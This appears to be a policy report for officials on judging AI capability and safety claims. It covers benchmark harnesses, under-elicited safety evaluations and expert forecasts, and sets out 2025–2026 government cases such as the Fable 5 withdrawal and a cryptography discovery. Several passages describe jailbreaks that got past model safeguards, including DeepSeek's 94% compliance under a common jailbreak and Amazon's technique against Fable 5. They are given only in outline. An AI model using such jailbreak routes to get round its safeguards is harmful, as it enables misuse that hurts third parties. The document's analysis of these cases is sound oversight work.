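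The test measured whether the model, with its normal safeguards off, could turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to these older flaws might have affected the results, since a model can learn published solutions in training. It built a second version of the test from flaws of the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0% on it.

So the claim and the test match only if the claim is about older flaws. But an official would also be wrong to play down the model because of its 39% score on recent flaws. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on the old flaws and 5.5% on the recent ones. Astra's score was about 1.3 times Sol's on the old test and about seven times Sol's on the new one. The old test probably made Astra look more capable than it was, and made its improvement over Sol look too small.

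An official without technical training could find all of these figures in OpenAI's post, but the 100% is in the second paragraph and the 39.0% is in a table near the end.

Working out what someone tested can be harder than this, because testers never test a model entirely by itself. They run it inside a harness, the software that controls the model's tools and what it remembers between steps. The same post reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives that figure, but reports 62.7% for the same model in the standard harness.

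OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this in July over GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the score to the harness. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, while OpenAI's version kept it and summarised older material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons need the same setup for everyone, without settings chosen by the provider.

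The standard harness is better for ranking companies' models, and OpenAI's harness is closer to what a paying customer, or an attacker, would use. When Astra came out, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly described the gap as "not a rounding error", but that doesn't make 62.7% the real score. An official worried about what an attacker could do with a model should pay more attention to the higher figure.

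### Safety reports that leave out the reasoning

The HAI guide is mainly about companies that overstate their models' capabilities. In a safety report, a company has an incentive to understate them, because it may have to argue that a model it wants to release *cannot* do something dangerous. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examines how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made this argument.

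The main complaint was that the companies reported results without explaining why the results showed that the model was safe. OpenAI's o3 did very well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and did not say what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro on six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 had stayed below the company's thresholds for concern but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant.

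Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies had not tried hard enough to bring out their models' full abilities, which can make a dangerous model look safe. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored a model at 0.21 that METR had scored at 0.51. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

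There are replies to both complaints. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and Stein-Perlman admitted to cherry-picking the examples of weak elicitation. One reader of the post defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that the tests require little long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model can do very well on them and still be of limited use in real life. This is a reasonable argument about construct validity, and the companies could have made it in their reports. Another reader agreed with the criticism of elicitation and said that Claude Sonnet 4 could already find unknown software flaws if people used it properly.

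Stein-Perlman doubted that better reports would change much, expecting the results to have little effect on companies' decisions. But Stein-Perlman's follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon stopped claiming that their most powerful models lacked dangerous biological abilities, and relied on safeguards to prevent misuse. Officials therefore had to judge how well the safeguards worked as well as what the models could do.

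Developers other than the largest companies also make weakly supported claims. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from 24 benchmark reports and 68 model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models. Only 38.1% of the claims were well supported, and 20.1% had no support. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsupported. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most regulations and frameworks of the time gave little guidance on rigorous reporting, which left developers free to omit a good deal.

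### Two honest briefings from one exam

Even a fully reported result can support opposite briefings. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

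The five best models scored 96% to 98% on the usual measure, the chance of a correct answer on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 out of 16. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

One adviser can therefore tell a minister that the best models get about 97% of easy questions right, while another can say that they fail about one simple task in seven on a stricter measure of dependability. Both advisers would be quoting different columns of the same table, but a minister who heard both might think that one was incompetent or biased. The choice of column matters even more for cheaper models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 69% on single tries and 19% on the stricter measure.

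A model's success rate is not enough to work out how often it will give 16 correct answers in a row. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were random, its success rate of 97.8% would give it 16 correct answers in a row about 70% of the time. It actually did so 92.4% of the time, because it tended to get the same few questions wrong every time. A ministry could find these repeated mistakes by first trying the model on the ministry's own work. Across all 18 models, though, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others, which a short trial could easily miss.

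The second adviser's version could also mislead by seeming to imply that people would do better. The people who tried the questions got 91% right on a single try, a lower score than any of the five best models, and nobody tested whether they could be right 16 times. The questions also don't represent everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so an office that uses AI only for text should see fewer failures.

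Kelly and colleagues work for Google, and a Google model marked the answers. But OpenAI's models took the top two places, which makes bias towards Google's own models less of a worry.

### A true statement that lasted about a year

In July 2025 a briefer could truthfully have written that AI was very bad at research-level mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, had just released Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of 50 exceptionally hard problems. The best model scored 6.25% on the day of the announcement, according to *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page on the prediction market Manifold. Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that most leading models scored zero.

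Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro then raised the record to 13%. GPT-5.2 Pro later raised it from 19% to 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

Some of this rise came from changes to the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens per problem, because they kept running out. In June 2026 Epoch AI fixed errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems. It corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If all 19 had been impossible to get right, the highest possible score before June would have been about 62%. So the corrections may explain part of the last jump, but not the rise from 6% to 38%, which was measured on the uncorrected problems.

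An official might also be suspicious on learning that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. A simple check is to compare a model's scores on the two sets of problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of those it could not. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a similar pattern for the next record holder (25% and 55%). If OpenAI had trained its models on the answers, they should have scored higher on the problems it could see.

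Tier 4 problems have known answers, so the 97.6% doesn't mean that AI has mastered research mathematics. On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 important problems that nobody had solved, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of them. It had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300, and had to write its proofs in a form that a computer could check, which can be a large job. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, it solved five. That result may soon be out of date too. By late November, Kelly and colleagues had listed a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, among recent advances.

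Careful testers specify when their claims apply. The title of Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* limits the claim to models of the time, but a busy summariser could easily drop "today's".

### The experts' own record

If test results go out of date so quickly, officials need people who can predict what is coming, which experts have often failed to do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and for "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) checked their predictions about four measures of AI progress. On average, the experts had given a probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Their predictions were furthest off about AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International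 Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The experts had put the chance of that happening by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters at 2.3%.

Knowledge of the subject seems to have helped, but an official who had asked the experts would still have heard that these results were unlikely. The sample is also small, with only four measures, all from a period of unusually fast progress. Across all the tournament's short-term questions, neither group was clearly more accurate. Accuracy also did not depend on how worried people were about catastrophe, so officials cannot yet use this record to choose between worried experts and calm ones.

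Experts can also be wrong about what AI can already do. In another study from 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The typical specialist did not expect it before 2030. When the institute and its partners ran the test, a model available in April 2025 already matched the team.

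Prediction markets have not always done better. In an undated snapshot of Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, traders gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026 and thought 60–70% was the most likely range.

All of these people expected too little of AI. A trial by METR found that experts made the opposite mistake about their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%, but they had taken 19% longer when they could use it. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

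The trial was small, and its finding was soon out of date. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers had become unwilling to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the experiment. People who still quote the 19% slowdown as a fact about AI in general are misapplying a sound result about tools from early 2025.

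People can underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its usefulness at the same time, because a model can improve rapidly on short, well-defined problems before it saves anyone much time in a large, messy project. An expert's good record on one of these questions is therefore weak evidence that they will be right about the other. The programmers, like the overconfident security officials, were sincere, and they had far more direct experience of what they were judging than a minister will have.

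### What a layperson can check

A civil servant with no technical training could have caught several of the problems described here. It takes a few minutes to find out who ran or paid for a test and what the testers compared the result with. Anyone who looks for human scores beside Gemini 2.5 Pro's results will see that there are none. The civil servant can also check what the report leaves out, starting with the date, the number of attempts, the safeguards and the result that would have changed the company's mind. A fixed list makes gaps easier to see. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks three companies' reports against one such list, STREAM, which covers tests of chemical and biological abilities.

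Other flaws take an expert to detect. A layperson can see that ARC-AGI-3 produced two scores but can't judge whether OpenAI's settings gave its model an unfair advantage. The errors in FrontierMath got past the expert mathematicians who wrote and vetted the problems, so a layperson could not have found them.

Claims that a model is safe depend even more on specialist judgement. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list what must be true before a model's failure on a test of dangerous abilities can reassure anyone. The testers must have thought of every important way the model could cause harm, chosen tasks that a dangerous model would certainly pass, and drawn out the model's full abilities. They thought that experts might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, but saw no clear way to do so for an AI acting on its own. They worked at MIRI, which wanted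 a halt to superintelligence development, so they had a reason to stress the gaps. They proposed that developers be required to publish their assumptions and the reasons for them, and that outside experts review them. This would still be useful to a non-technical official, who could not do the review but could check that someone independent had done it.

Technical experts are not always the best judges of a capability claim, because judging whether a test resembles the real job takes knowledge of the job, and officials may know more about that than AI researchers do. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 records of research papers and found only 12 on evaluating AI for foreign policy. They also note that few working diplomats have helped to check such tests. If a company says that its model is good at preparing negotiations, an engineer can confirm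 its test score, but an experienced negotiator can better judge whether the test resembled a negotiation.

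## Government decisions taken on other people's assessments, 2025 and 2026

Few officials can compare an AI model's test results with its performance in real work before they have to act on those results. In June 2026 the US government forced a company to withdraw its two best AI models about a day after a cabinet member heard of a problem with one of them. The public records of that case and four others from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to trace a claim most of the way from the people who made it to the officials who acted on it. Every record has gaps because governments and companies have not made all of it public.

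### DeepSeek and the size of China's lag

In 2024, before releasing its first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), OpenAI told senior American officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek caught up. The Washington Times (2025) reported this from a talk by Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The estimate was right, but both the officials and OpenAI were still shocked, as OpenAI had not expected a Chinese company to catch up first. Officials without technical training could have asked which competitors the estimate covered.

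DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, and people soon began to argue about its cost. In its technical report on V3, the model R1 was built on, DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this figure left out earlier research and experiments, but many people repeated it as the full cost of the model.

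The H800 was a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, the full-strength version. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 in *DeepSeek Debates* (2025), but it counted all chips of the H100's generation, including weakened ones, and warned readers not to confuse this total with a count of H100s.

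Outsiders could not count the chips, and both sides had interests that made their claims hard to trust. DeepSeek had good reason to hide any banned chips. Wang had just taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War", and Scale had received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

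President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke it. But Trump had promised to do so during his campaign, so R1 could only be used to justify the decision afterwards. American intelligence agencies have not made public what they thought of DeepSeek at the time.

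Eight months later, the government agency NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI, which is part of NIST, had compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It reported that the best American model did better on almost all of them and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who is responsible for CAISI, summed this up as "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

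"Over 20% more" could mean 60 tasks out of 100 against 50, or 70 against 50 if CAISI was counting percentage points. Neither gap is obviously "far behind". CAISI also tested models from only one Chinese company. It found that an American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but this has no bearing on the $5.6 million, because training a model and running it are separate expenses.

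In CAISI's safeguard tests, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick to get round a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models. This makes DeepSeek's model easier to misuse. Lutnick called the whole result "weakness", but a model with weak safeguards can still be very capable.

An official who suspects CAISI of favouring American companies can still learn from how its results change over time. CAISI tested a newer DeepSeek model in April 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). If any bias is the same in each evaluation, a change in the reported gap between American and DeepSeek models is more trustworthy than the size of the gap.

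Other estimates measure the gap in months. Sacks said in June 2025 that China was perhaps three to six months behind. Epoch AI's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023* (2026) found gaps of four to 14 months. The importance of a lag depends on how fast the leaders are improving. If the length of cyber tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, a seven-month lag would mean that American models could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long. A four-month lag would make the ratio 1.8, and a 14-month lag nearly eight.

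On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). According to Reuters, an American official said the US government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

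The disagreement matters because blocking Chinese companies' access to American models would widen the gap a good deal in the first case and much less in the second. Much of the evidence probably comes from American companies' records of who used their models. If so, the government is relying mainly on information from the companies that were harmed.

Some researchers think Washington has misunderstood what China is trying to do. The Transformer article, which draws on a forthcoming paper, argues that American companies promoted the idea of a race with China because it helped them win contracts and avoid regulation. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at most tasks), and that OpenAI needed billions to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was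 a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times. China's most comprehensive AI strategy does not mention AGI, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise the country's computing power, as a state AGI project would require.

There are good replies to this. A secret programme would not appear in a published strategy, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have said they are pursuing AGI. American companies don't all want the same policy either, since Nvidia opposes export controls on chips and Anthropic wants them tighter. And DeepSeek did catch up, regardless of who stood to gain from warning that a Chinese company might. The article discloses an awkward connection of its own, which is that Transformer's main funder also supported two of the think tanks that helped shape American policy on China under President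 Biden.

CAISI's tests measure how far behind Chinese models are, but they don't show whether Beijing is racing towards AGI. An American official who treats a small gap as proof of a race is guessing at Beijing's intentions from test scores. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI its top recommendation. It told The Washington Times that it votes on recommendations in secret, so outsiders can't tell what evidence persuaded its members.

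### Mythos Preview and the warning to banks

Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 were easier to check, because the company let other people use the model. It said Mythos could find unknown flaws in software, including code that experts had studied for decades, and combine them into complete attacks. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave access to 12 American technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more software companies, so that they could repair their own systems. A company told of a flaw in its own software can confirm it without trusting Anthropic.

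Two governments also tested the model. The US National Security Agency (NSA) was testing Mythos in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. The NSA has not said what it found. AISI published its results, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities* summarised them as showing that the model had a limited success rate but could sometimes carry out an intrusion in several stages. AISI later described Mythos Preview as the first model to beat its small, weakly defended test network. AISI had therefore confirmed what the model could do at its best on a simulated network, which was a narrower claim than Anthropic's.

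According to Claw Times, CNBC reported that Anthropic briefed senior members of the Trump administration. Vice President Vance held a call with the heads of technology companies before the release. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of major banks to discuss Mythos. Bessent led the administration's response largely because attacks using Mythos could threaten the financial system. The bankers therefore heard a warning about computer security from two financial officials, who had probably heard it from Anthropic or from people Anthropic had briefed.

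The public record does not show what Anthropic told officials, or whether Bessent had seen any results from the NSA or AISI when he met the banks. This may not have mattered for this decision, because asking banks to look for flaws in their own software has little downside and does some good even if the model proves less dangerous than Anthropic believes. An official who gave Anthropic's claim only a one in five chance of being right could sensibly have passed it on.

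Bessent also had a reason to take Anthropic's warning seriously that did not depend on any test. The company was giving up revenue by refusing to sell its best product to most customers, which made the warning more credible. But this was weaker evidence than it looked, because the restrictions also made the model famous, and foreign governments and businesses were soon pressing for access.

Later evidence supported the claim about capability better than the fear of attacks. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower, but the NCSC traced most of that autumn's rise in attacks to cheaper and more widely available tools.

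Allied governments also heard directly from developers. In April OpenAI began briefing members of the Five Eyes on its cybersecurity model, partly to sign them up as users. Two months later the five governments issued their joint forecast about cyber operations. The governments have their own experts, but they may also have relied partly on the same few company briefings.

### Two models withdrawn in a day

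On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted organisations, while the public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

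Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials. By the following evening Lutnick had sent Anthropic a letter under export control law that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

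The finding went from the researchers to their chief executive, then to White House officials, then to the treasury secretary, and then to the commerce secretary. Neither secretary is a technical expert. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the two Silicon Valley figures who had shaped the administration's AI policy, were stepping back or preparing to leave at the time. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, but the order covered only Anthropic's. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach Mythos's level.

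Nobody has published the evidence behind the order. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence. Just Security notes that the government does not make letters of this kind public. It is also unknown whether any government expert had tried the jailbreak before the letter went out.

The two sides described the same finding very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports Sacks's claims that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta, read Amazon's report and told Axios that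 officials had reacted far more strongly than its contents justified. Her opinion is not quite independent, because Anthropic chose to show her the report, but she was one of the few people outside the dispute who had read it.

Both sides left something out. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only that the model had identified flaws. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published 18 days later, adds that in one case the model had also written code showing how a flaw could be exploited, which is closer to what Sacks had described. But Anthropic also reported that all eight other models it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, foreigners who were cut off from Fable could still get everything this jailbreak had revealed from other models. An official might reasonably have asked how many attempts those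 models needed and how much help they had, since "could" leaves both open.

Details changed again as commentators retold the story. Anthropic had called the flaws "previously known", and three days later Rozenshtein described them as previously known to the government. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, wrote that Anthropic said the jailbreak affected models already on the market, but Anthropic's point was that those models could find the flaws without any jailbreak. Both writers are specialists and may have had other sources, but a minister's staff could easily have taken either version as the company's position.

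The government had a stronger argument than the flaws themselves, which was that if one team got around Fable's safeguards within days, another might reach the full abilities of Mythos. Anthropic accepted that someone would probably find a general jailbreak eventually, though no tester had yet done so. But this argument applies to every leading model, since many experts think all of them can be jailbroken to some extent. An official who acts on it needs to know how much more dangerous the underlying model is than the others, and Amazon's researchers had not shown that.

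The argument also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A way round Fable's safeguards is no reason to withdraw a model that never had most of them and that only trusted organisations could use. Other reports suggest a better reason. Herrera and Nolan cite a report in *The Washington Post* that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also lists concern about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported causes.

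Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court, and the defence secretary celebrated the order. Amazon's warning may therefore have given officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted.

Amazon was persuasive because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Calvert's work on biased advisers suggests that decision-makers should pay particular attention to advisers who speak against their known leaning, as Amazon did. Amazon's willingness to hurt its own investment was a reason to believe Jassy was sincere, but it did not show that the jailbreak was serious.

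The order also affected people who had no part in the dispute. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order shut out cyber defenders in partner countries. Their governments had to accept an American judgement without being able to examine the evidence for it.

CAISI joined the talks after the order, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls altogether. He did so after Anthropic agreed to several security conditions, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests more often.

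Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's verdict is public only in Anthropic's words. If it is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose failure led to the order.

### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI showed the White House what GPT-5.6 could do before launching it. Two White House offices then asked the company to release the model only to partners the government had approved, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

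The description "Mythos-like" reduces a set of test results to a comparison with a model that had frightened Washington. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that in OpenAI's own tests GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, made progress towards attacking two web browsers but did not produce a working attack. OpenAI put it below the "Critical" tier of its own scale, and it appeared to be slightly behind Mythos 5. The description may still have been fair, but nobody has published the standard the government used.

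The limited release of OpenAI's GPT 5.6 began on 26 June. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Everyone got access on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given approval, but a White House official denied it, saying, "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

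Altman had told employees before the launch that he hoped for a full release a "couple of weeks later", and it came 13 days after the limited one. Without CAISI's results, the dates don't show whether it found nothing worrying, found something that OpenAI quickly fixed, or made findings that had no effect on the release.

Trump's executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that licensing exists anyway, because any company that declines a government request now knows that Anthropic was banned after refusing one. The White House replies that companies decide for themselves when to release a model. The ban is the critics' strongest evidence, since a request is hardly voluntary if refusing it can lead to a ban. But one ban does not show what the government would do to the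 next company that refused, and the Center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

In August, the administration reportedly completed its framework for testing new models and kept it secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to Britain, because AISI can check American companies' claims before a launch only if those companies give it early access. While the framework stays secret, outsiders cannot tell what test result would lead the government to object.

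### What a British confirmation adds

In the most recent case, the public does not know what was discovered. On 2 December the NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Britain's NCSC confirmed the next day that there was a new and valid discovery. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), that unreleased models of theirs had each found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, which is sensible if publishing them would help attackers. These weaknesses are almost certainly the discoveries the two agencies meant.

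Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse declined to identify the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment. The office probably relied on the NCSC, so its agreement would add no further evidence.

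How much the NCSC's own confirmation adds depends on what the Americans sent. An expert who has a mathematical method can often check it conclusively, which is not true of most AI capability claims, and the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which has employed codebreakers for a century. The confirmation is strong evidence if GCHQ's mathematicians received the method and worked through it, but it adds little if they received only a description and the NSA's assurance. "Valid" suggests that someone checked, but Whitehouse did not say who.

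Suppose, for illustration, that an NCSC that only repeats the NSA confirms every such report, while an NCSC that checks for itself confirms 95% of true reports and 10% of false ones. The likelihood ratio of its confirmation is then 1 if it repeats and 9.5 if it checks. A listener who thinks the two equally likely should expect a confirmation 97.5% of the time when the report is true and 55% when it is false, a ratio of about 1.8. Whitehouse could have made the confirmation several times more informative, without revealing the method, by adding one sentence about what his staff had seen.

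The confirmation also cleared up a confusion. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published research on a theoretical quantum-computing attack on the newer encryption meant to replace today's. Whitehouse said the discovery was separate from this research and concerned algorithms in use now. He also did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. A listener can use these statements without knowing the method, but still has to trust the speaker.

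The wording changed slightly as others repeated it. The NSA and two other American agencies said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This leaves room for an immediate but narrow threat, for instance to a few very sensitive networks. Whitehouse said there was "no immediate threat", which is a stronger claim, and The News International wrote that the danger was neither imminent nor pervasive. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, instead presented the NSA as disagreeing with the rest of the government, because it had also told operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. But the NSA had signed the reassuring statement too, and the two messages are compatible if the risk falls mainly on those networks.

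The organisations that know most have acted on the discovery to different degrees. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move to the newer encryption to the first half of 2027. The NSA asked a small group of users to move faster, while Scripps News' *AI advances could threaten the encryption protecting your data* (2026) reports that the agency and major technology companies urged stronger encryption more generally. The NCSC kept its existing deadline of 2030 for the most important British systems, though Whitehouse insisted that it was not optional. An official who can't judge the mathematics can still infer that the NCSC probably doesn't believe ordinary networks are in urgent danger, since it would hardly leave them four years if it did.

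The finders could also prove their claim to outsiders without explaining their method. An independent cryptographer could set them a new problem that nobody should be able to solve, then check their answer. This would probably reveal which algorithm was weak, which the companies have so far chosen not to disclose. Governments that are not close American allies, including China's, therefore have to decide how far to believe a claim about their own encryption based on the word of two American companies and two allied intelligence services.

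### When the tests came

Someone other than the developer ran tests in most of these cases, but the results seldom had a visible effect on what officials decided.

| Decision | Independent testing | Visible effect on the decision | Still closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of the AI order, January 2025 | CAISI tested DeepSeek eight months later | None | Intelligence assessments of DeepSeek |
| Warning to banks, April 2026 | The NSA and AISI tested Mythos Preview that month | Unclear | Anthropic's briefings; the NSA's results |
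| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The US government and AISI tested Fable's safeguards before launch, and CAISI tested them again after the order | Earlier tests did not prevent it; later ones may have helped end it | Amazon's report; the government's evidence; CAISI's results |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | CAISI tested it during the limited release | Full release came when OpenAI had hoped | CAISI's results; the standard it applied |
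| Advice on encryption, December 2026 | The NSA and perhaps the NCSC checked the discovery | The NSA urged speed; the NCSC kept its deadline | The algorithms and methods; what the NCSC saw |

These famous cases may give too gloomy a picture. When a state evaluator finds a problem and the company fixes it before launch, there is no crisis to report. Officials also had reasons to act that no test could settle, such as their suspicions about a foreign company on Anthropic's list.

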